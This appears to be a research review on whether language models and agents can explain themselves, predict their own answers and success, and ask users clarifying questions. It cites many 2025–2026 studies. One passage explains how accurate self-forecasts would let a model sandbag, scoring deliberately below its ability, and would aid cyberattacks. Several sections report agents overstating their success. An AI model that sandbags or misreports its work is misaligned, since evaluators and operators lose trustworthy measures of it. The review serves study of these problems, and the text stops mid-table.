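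The comparison also favours AXIS because the researchers reported its best explanation from all the rounds, as rated by the same judge, while the model alone had one attempt. If each explanation were equally likely to score 3 or 4, a single attempt would average 3.5 and the best of five independent attempts would average 3.97. Picking the best attempt would alone add 0.47, which is within the range of gains in the table. Successive explanations from AXIS are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

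AXIS did worst when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle. The language models seemed to assume that every driver followed the rules, so they never tried simulating a driver who broke them. Even if a simulator answers every question correctly, the cause can go undiscovered when none of the questions test for it.

### Whether contrasts help people

Winikoff tested contrastive explanations on people, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 participants, who read three scenarios for each machine. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive versions.

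People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. Trust was higher with contrastive explanations: on a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. People also felt they understood the machine better in one scenario, but this may be chance, since the p-value was 0.04 and the study tested six scenarios.

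Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. Lower confidence would be useful if the machine had made a mistake, but the study did not include an untrustworthy machine, so it cannot show whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones.

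A poorly chosen foil may explain some of the mixed preferences. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. A reader who had never considered tossing would probably want to know that. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil.

### Language models' predictions of their own answers

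A language model can produce a fluent what-if explanation without a simulator or a list of assumptions. Such an explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it matches what the model would do. Researchers can test faithfulness by asking the model the changed question in a new session.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135, and outputs a statement that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. If the prediction actually changes at 128, the statement is true but gives a doctor a poor idea of the threshold. With 132 in place of 110, the statement would be false.

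The researchers tested seven models on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. They first collected each model's prediction for every possible case, so they knew where its answers changed. When they asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. The changes OpenAI's o3 gave always worked, but they overshot by 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest possible distance in the three tasks. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time.

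When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over all tasks, the models found the smallest change 15% of the time.

Random variation in the answers does not explain these failures. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) objects that an earlier test of this kind is sound only for models that always give the same answer to the same question. But when Mayne and colleagues varied the wording of the income question 50 times, 91% of the changes that had failed for Llama 3.3 70B still failed every time. Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures either, because o3 could always identify the closest of four cases. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning records and found no attempt to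 predict its own answer. Telling the model to make such a prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten models from two older families edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own judgements. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. These tasks may be easier, since changing "terrible" to "great" is often enough to reverse the judgement of a review.

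In the same study, when a model had to identify the key evidence before making its edit, the edits were smaller and matched the evidence that people had marked more closely, but they reversed the model's judgement less often. Readers would probably find these explanations more plausible, although they were less faithful to the model.

An explanation can still be useful if it does not identify the exact point at which an answer changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations help an observer predict their answers to similar cases. The observers were five other language models, which made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

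gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the initial error rate, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas.

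Some explanations were badly misleading. All five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation about 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle, though plausible, did not describe its behaviour.

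These results are more encouraging than those from 2025, partly because the task is different. A model that correctly reports that age mattered most can help an observer predict its next answer, even if it cannot identify the exact age at which that answer would change.

The 2026 study also found some evidence of introspection, meaning access to information about oneself that outside observers don't have. A model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Liu and colleagues describe further evidence. When researchers insert the internal pattern for a concept into a model and ask whether it notices anything, the model sometimes identifies the concept, but not reliably. In another study, GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well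 as people can, while the earlier GPT-4o could not.

An operator can check a model's claim about how it would answer a changed question by asking it that question. Checking such a claim is harder when an agent has already sent emails or altered files, because the operator would first have to restore everything to its earlier state or build a copy of the environment in which the agent can safely try again.

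## Language-model agents that predict whether they will succeed

An operator who delegates a long coding job needs to know beforehand whether the agent is likely to get it right, because undoing a bad attempt can cost more than the job itself. Research on such forecasts started with short questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), for "probability that I know", a language model's estimate of the chance that it can answer a given question correctly. Kaddour and colleagues extend this to agents as P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

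P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I).

An agent may estimate its chance of success from the task description alone, or it may also use a half-finished attempt or a completed solution. It can therefore give several estimates for the same task.

Success is harder to predict on a multi-step task than on a factual question. Whether a model can name the capital of France depends mostly on whether it has learned that fact. Fixing a bug takes a series of file edits, commands and test runs, whose results aren't available when the agent makes its forecast. Small errors in estimating the chance of success at each step also compound. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right has a 54% chance of getting them all right, but if it estimates 99% per step, it will forecast 82%. Agents can sometimes repair an earlier mistake, so a forecast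 also has to account for the chance that they notice it.

### Forecasts before short coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models from 2024 and 2025 how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The models gave a percentage for each task without attempting it, and attempted the tasks separately.

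Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be very costly. Most models still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so greater general capability doesn't reliably improve these predictions.

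The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting the result. But the models might have made better forecasts with time to think about the task's difficulty.

### Contracts that can lose money

A second experiment tested how models use their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation so the model could learn from them.

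The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The researchers used every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once (2⁹ = 512 sequences), so half of all the contracts were solvable. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that accepted only the solvable contracts would earn $0.50 per contract offered. Tasks that every model solves or every model fails may be easier to tell apart than borderline ones, so the test could overstate how well the models judge their own abilities.

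Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) learned to decline contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. After repeated failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, despite instructions in the prompt to treat past failures as evidence of overconfidence.

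The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they hardly got better at telling solvable ones from unsolvable ones. For example, if 50 of 100 contracts are solvable, an agent that accepts 90, including 48 solvable ones, earns 48 − 42 = $6. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about, and 35 of those are solvable, it earns 35 − 15 = $20. Its ranking of the contracts can be the same in both cases, so a mediocre ranking helps an agent only if it declines enough work.

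### Reasonable choices from inflated estimates

An agent can make bad decisions because its beliefs are wrong or because it uses correct beliefs poorly. To find out which applied here, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. They let the threshold vary with how much money the model had made so far. Nearly all decisions fitted this pattern.

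The thresholds also indicate how the models weighed losses against gains. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the model's current profit and u is the value it places on a given profit. Someone who cares only about average earnings has a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, losing a dollar is 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were cautious in this sense, which explains why a modest drop in Sonnet 3.5's confidence caused a large drop in the number of contracts it accepted.

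Barkan and colleagues conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the models' own estimates. An agent that believes it has an 80% chance of success is right to accept a contract on these terms, but it earns nothing on average if its true chance is 50%.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The researchers count every model's preference for more money over less as a sign of rationality, but the equation above guarantees this result for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The models also stated their confidence and then their decision in the same line of text, which may have encouraged them to make the two match.

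### Predicted and actual success on longer tasks

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects. The average task requires 107 lines of code across about four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but not run code, so it couldn't test the solution.

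The table gives the average estimate at each stage.

| When the agent estimated | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
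| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

On Barkan and colleagues' contract terms, an agent with Gemini 3 Pro's record would lose money quickly. If it accepted every contract, it would average

0.22 × $1 − 0.78 × $1 = −$0.56

per contract, or a loss of about $5 over nine. By its own estimate of 77%, it would expect to gain $0.54 each time. Even a cautious agent with a threshold of 0.7 would accept a typical contract.

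The errors leaned towards overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the success estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain this. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

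Seeing the finished work did not clearly improve the models' predictions. All three distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the task than after it. For Opus 4.5, the AUROC was 0.64 before (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). For GPT-5.2 Codex, it was 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70). With intervals this wide, the difference could easily be chance. The models all worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement does not count as three independent results. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, since Gemini's estimate was off by 55 points and a success rate of 22 in 100 has a margin of error of only about 8.

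Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the exact name of an option would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading a tidy-looking patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

### What looking for bugs changes

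In the last condition, the researchers told the agent to find problems with the patch before estimating its chance of being correct. One incorrect patch added a single line to a library catalogue's code. An ordinary reviewer thought the addition was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave it a 25% chance.

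On average, this instruction brought all three models' post-task estimates closer to the truth and more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52. But anything that lowers all of an overconfident agent's estimates will make it look better calibrated. It is more useful to know whether the instruction lowers estimates more for bad patches than for good ones.

GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on patches that worked (11 points) as on patches that failed (12 points). Gemini 3 Pro lowered its estimates by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Opus 4.5 by 8 and 16. These two models therefore seem to have found some real faults, although the difference between working and failing patches was not statistically significant for either.

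For GPT-5.2 Codex, rescaling the estimates is cheaper than the bug-hunting instruction and reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the instruction reduced it only to 0.30. Neither method helped to separate good patches from bad. If an operator has 100 patches, 65 of them faulty, and uses these estimates to choose 50 to check, she will find about half of the faulty ones, whether the estimates average 73% or 35%.

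The corrected average does help her decide whether to check the agent's patches at all. With an estimate of 73%, she might let them through unchecked, but with 35% she knows that this kind of work needs checking, though she still doesn't know where to begin. To make the correction, she needs past results from similar work, because a correction learned on easy tasks may be too small for hard ones.

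### Whether confidence rises or falls during a task

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a program, and estimated its chance of success after each one. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

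Kaddour and colleagues report nearly the opposite effect, which they call "cold feet". Between the first and last checks during the task, confidence fell in 97% of Opus 4.5's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2 Codex's.

The two teams had no models in common and used different tasks, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. SWE-bench Pro requires larger code changes, so models may be less confident on it. But the methods also differ in several ways that could push confidence in opposite directions.

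Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for an estimate and told it that it had more tool calls than it needed. Kaddour and colleagues had an agent examine a partial record of the work and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. An agent judging a partial record may mark down work for being unfinished. Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 17% three quarters of the way through and 61% once the patch was complete, which supports this reading.

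The averages also cover different sets of runs. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues used its last estimate for all the remaining steps, so their later averages include many finished runs, on which an agent may be most confident. Kaddour and colleagues compared runs at the same fraction of their length, so every run was still in progress. Testing one model under both procedures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

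The experiments agree more closely on whether a change in confidence helps predict the outcome, which matters more to an operator than the direction of the change. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, average confidence in successful runs stayed within 5 points of average confidence in failed runs throughout. Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly further in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). An operator who stopped its runs when confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed at least as often as runs that were going to fail.

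At first, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved discrimination. But it also gradually rose on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps discrimination was worse than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised Barkan and colleagues. Liu and colleagues describe related work in which long reasoning improved a model's answers but made its self-assessment less accurate.

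### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Confidence may not be the best self-rating for predicting whether a model will succeed. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested other ratings drawn from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate their situation. After each answer, 12 language models rated their confidence, effort, ability and understanding from 1 to 10, along with three qualities closer to emotion, such as pleasantness. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025. They were tested on 38 kinds of task, from chess problems to reading comprehension.

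Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 points higher than confidence for commercial models and 9 points higher for open ones. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, but effort was most often the best. It worked best on tasks that needed reasoning. Ability and confidence did better on factual recall, which makes sense because a model can fail to recall a fact without any effort.

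A model's rating of its effort still helped to predict failure after the researchers accounted for question and answer length and an outside rating of difficulty. This suggests that the effort rating reflects more than length or obvious difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, so the rating seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

The models gave these ratings after answering, too late to avoid a mistake. In another test, on hard questions, models considered their effort, ability or confidence beforehand and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it was right on 35% of the questions it chose to answer after considering its confidence, 39% after considering effort and 41% after considering all three. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed between 52% and 53% throughout.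 Its ratings were informative, but it rarely acted on them. For the same reason, an agent that could ask its user for help might fail to ask.

Nearly all these tasks were short, and no agent in this study was asked to rate its effort before an hour of work on a software project. An effort rating of 8 is also not a probability, so an agent would need a record of past results to price a contract with it.

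### Models released in 2026

In more recent tests, one model usually rated its own work too low, but judging finished work remains difficult. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested forecasts of success on command-line tasks, such as configuring a server. They ran every task 32 times per model, which gives a much better estimate of the chance of success than a single attempt does.

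| Model | Success on the easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is a large model from 2026, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them successful, so its forecast was more accurate than its review, as in Kaddour and colleagues' browser example.

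For *AgentTime*, a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes giving itself more than 90 for work that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

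Opus 5 averaged about 97% on the first attempt, which left little room to overestimate its score. When it did badly, its predictions were as inaccurate as GPT-5.6 Sol's. On one very large program, both models detected that the work had gone poorly and predicted scores of about 70%, but Opus 5 scored 7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.5%.

In the same study, the agents were not optimistic about time and mostly expected tasks to take longer than they did. Opus 4.8's average prediction was fairly close, at 99 minutes compared with an actual average of 85, but it was poor at predicting which tasks would be long. It predicted roughly an hour and a half for almost everything, and when one task took twice as long as another, its forecast was only about 18% higher.

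In the most recent test, reported in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models reviewed 2,180 finished code solutions, half of them wrong, without being told who wrote them. The models included Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) and GPT-6 Astra. On average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude models were among the lenient reviewers, which accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

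Most of these solutions came from other models, so this isn't purely a test of self-assessment, but the same models also had to decide when their own work was done. In the main experiment, each agent worked through 20 requests on one software project, building on its earlier work. Agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests often missed mistakes. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Without feedback, the agents finished 51% of the projects with everything working. When they were told after each failed request that verification had failed, and nothing more, this rose to 59%. The agents could fix some of their mistakes once they knew about them, so part of the loss came from not knowing the mistakes were there.

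### Training an agent to forecast

Developers can reward an agent for accurate forecasts as well as for success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to play text games in which it carries out household chores. After every action, the agent stated its confidence c that the whole game would end in success. Once the game was over, each statement earned

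reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Earlier methods used similar rewards for single answers, while this one judges each step by the final result.

The agent's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.2 and the agent states 0.5, the reward is 0.75 whether it succeeds or fails. If it states 0.2, the reward is 0.36 when it succeeds and 0.96 when it fails, for an average of 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84.

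Hathidara tried four versions of this training. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful games. Average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.12 or less. An agent could achieve much of this improvement by learning that it usually fails, without any insight into particular games.

Discrimination also improved somewhat. The AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while the agent's overall success rate stayed at about 20%.

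Hathidara then separated two abilities that these figures combine, recognising which games are hard and recognising which attempts at the same game are going badly. In the household game, only the ability to recognise hard games seems to have improved. In a second game, the agent also got better at telling good attempts from bad ones, but only in the first few steps. Such an agent could help an operator decide which jobs to give it, but would be less help in deciding whether to stop a job already under way.

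Ordinary training can also narrow the gap between an agent's predictions and its results without improving the predictions much. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on command-line tasks. On Suvarna and colleagues' easier set, it was 16 points less overconfident than the original. Most of that improvement came from a 13-point higher success rate, while its average prediction fell by only about 3 points, from 80% to 77%.

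Better forecasts would also make some kinds of misuse easier. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail is more dangerous. Better forecasts would also help with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model is aiming for 50% on a 100-question test and predicts that it can answer every question correctly. It gives wrong answers to 50 and tries on the rest. If it gets only 70% of those right, it will score 35%, a shortfall that Barkan and colleagues think would probably be noticeable. A model trained to predict its own accuracy could hit the 50% target.

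## Language-model agents that ask the user for missing information

An agent that is able to do a job can still do it wrong if the request leaves something out. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking the user one question at the start would have filled this gap in the agent's knowledge.

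*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 real requests for changes to software projects and found that each left out, on average, 4.5 points that mattered for the code. An agent can work out some of these from the existing code, which takes less effort than asking the user. But in tests where coding agents had nobody to ask, failure to work out such points was the main problem in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the set-up.

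### When a question is worth asking

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AMBIG-SWE*, test whether coding agents can detect that a request is incomplete, ask a targeted question and make use of the answer. Many missing details don't matter, so an agent also has to judge which ones do. That makes four steps:

1. Notice that something is missing.
2. Judge whether it matters.
3. Ask a question that would settle it.
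4. Use the answer.

The agent preparing the quarterly report could fail at any of these steps. It might not notice that "quarter" has two meanings, or it might ask about a minor detail such as the font instead. It might ask a question too vague to settle the meaning, such as whether the user has "any preferences about dates". Or it might get the right answer but update only half the table.

For the second step, an agent can use the same rule as a robot deciding whether to explain itself: a question is worth asking when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of the interruption. With p now the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the time a wrong guess costs and C the time the question costs, the agent should ask a question that would settle the matter when

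p × L > C.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, a wrong guess would waste 40 minutes, and asking the user takes 5 minutes. Asking would avoid an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, which is more than the 5 minutes it takes, so the agent should ask. It should guess only if its chance of being wrong is below 5/40, or 12.5%. For a mistake that would waste 400 minutes, such as sending a wrong email to every customer, the threshold falls to 1.25%.

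The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. An overconfident agent that puts its chance of a wrong guess at 10% instead of 30% will expect a benefit of only 4 minutes and won't ask. Even if the agent correctly puts p at 30%, a question so vague that the answer settles the matter only one time in three also has an expected benefit of 4 minutes, and isn't worth asking in that form.

### How often computer-use agents ask

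*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as computer-use agents, which work in a web browser on someone's behalf. The 74 tasks came from existing benchmarks. In the 38 information tasks, the agent had to find and compare facts on live websites. In the 36 action tasks, it used a replica of a real site to do things such as book a stay or send an email.

Another language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played the user. It received the full instruction and the profile of one of 44 invented people, then wrote the request as that person would. For example, a retired user might leave out a website's name or add that she wants to see a fixed price before the agent sends an offer. The agent saw only this request and could ask the simulated user up to five questions. For comparison, each agent also did every task with the full instruction.

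The average completion score fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. The table shows how often the agents asked at least one question about a rewritten request.

| Model | Information tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
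| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Users left out more on the information tasks, where the agents asked least. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Asking about a stated requirement doesn't get the agent any missing information, but it can be a useful check before an irreversible step. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of the runs in which the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation.

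Better questions would have prevented only some of the failures. Of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same model did with the original instruction, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent worked on a requirement the user had raised and still got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped before the last step because the user had asked it to, and the automatic checker marked this as a failure.

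### Why runs with and without questions are hard to compare

Comparing the runs in which an agent asked a question with those in which it didn't can make questions look harmful even when they help, because agents ask more often when a task is hard. Suppose a question always raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 30% to 40% on hard ones. An agent does 100 tasks of each kind and asks about 10 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones. On average, it will succeed in 29 of the 60 runs with a question (48%) and 87 of the 140 without (62%).

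Li, Cao and colleagues found signs of this pattern on information tasks, where agents asked in 7.5% of runs when the same model had also failed with the original instruction and in 2.9% when it had succeeded. Comparing runs of the same task removes this problem, but runs with a question then scored higher for four models and lower for five. Some of these comparisons covered fewer than ten tasks.

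The researchers therefore gave GPT-6 Astra the same opening requests again, but required it to ask at least one question before acting. The share of rewritten requests that led to a question rose from 38% to 100%, and each run took 9.5 more steps on average. The completion score fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.042 to +0.018).

On action tasks with the original instructions, which were already complete, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five runs went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five new failures, the simulated user had invented a condition, such as a year for which the replica site had no data, and the agent followed it.

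The experiment shows that requiring an agent to ask questions doesn't solve the problem, at least for this model. Good questions could still be useful, since the agent had to ask even when it had nothing worth asking, and some of the answers were wrong.

### Testing a question before asking it

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a coding agent check whether a question matters before asking the user. For example, the agent could run this check when a user wants a program that finds the most common word in a text.

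1. The agent lists as many questions as it can, over several rounds, and merges duplicates. For each question, it writes two plausible answers. One question might be which word to return when two are equally common, and the answers might be the first in the alphabet or the first in the text.
2. It discards questions that don't concern what the program must do. It also discards those that the request already answers, and has to cite the passage that does so.
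3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that follow one answer and three that follow the other. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree on it. If the groups' outputs differ on any input, the question stays. Given the text "pear apple", one group returns "apple" and the other "pear", so the question about ties survives.
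4. It asks one of the surviving questions, then uses the answer to choose the next one or to stop. If the user replies that the text is always in lower case, for instance, the agent no longer needs to ask about capital letters.

An older method, ClarifyGPT, also runs programs, but it writes them all from the same request and asks about any disagreement between them. A bug in one of the programs may cause such a disagreement. Tying each group to an answer and requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that a bug will be mistaken for an ambiguity in the request.

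Fang and colleagues tested the methods with four models on 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per request. The benchmark, which several of the same researchers built, lists the key questions for each incomplete request. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that match a new item on the list, recall is the share of the list that the agent covers, and F1 combines the two. Direct prompting tells the model to either ask a question or write the code. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews this choice.

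| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

Direct prompting makes agents ask too few questions, and ClarifyGPT makes them ask too many that don't matter. CONTRA does better on both counts, but it still misses more than half of the key questions, and more than half of the questions it asks are not key ones.

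The researchers also tested the method with GPT-5-mini, removing one part at a time. Without the test programs, precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, so the test also discards some good questions. Precision fell more when they removed either of two parts that need less computation. It fell to 26.5% without the check for questions that the request already answers, and to 21.0% when the agent did not use earlier answers to choose the next question. A check for already answered questions might have caught many of the questions about stated requirements in PersonaCUABench.

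The test programs also limit where the full method can work. An agent can write and run six versions of a small program in a sandbox to see whether a question matters, but it can't do the same with hotel bookings.

### Vague words and piecemeal questions

A vague word may be harder to notice than a missing detail, because the request looks complete. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o, by now an old model, solved 89% of the problems when everything was stated and 9% when it had to guess. Its score was lowest with vague terms (6.7%), but only slightly higher with missing goals (9.8%) or missing conditions (10.4%).

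In a second test, eleven coding agents could question a scripted user. The score for each missing condition that an agent recovered was

1 / log₂(turn + 1),

so a condition was worth 1 if the agent recovered it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered 64% of the missing conditions, but the first needed 2.4 turns on average and the second 1.6. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and only then realise that it also needed the sort order.

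GPT5-Coder put its questions into one message, recovered 95% of the conditions and needed 1.5 turns. One message with two questions is better than two messages for a user who has to stop other work to reply. But the score counts only turns, so an agent that sends 20 questions at once can score very well.

### When an answer comes too late

A question also loses value as the work proceeds. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit,

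value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − c),

where c is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. In the example with the 40-minute mistake, a question is worth 12 minutes at the start. If the agent can no longer avoid 60% of the loss, the same question is worth at most 4.8 minutes, slightly less than it costs.

To measure the decline, the researchers removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it later, in a message from the user, at one of five points. Each point was a percentage of the number of actions the agent usually needed with the full request. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed the gap. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro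 contains code repairs.

| Missing information | Never given | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
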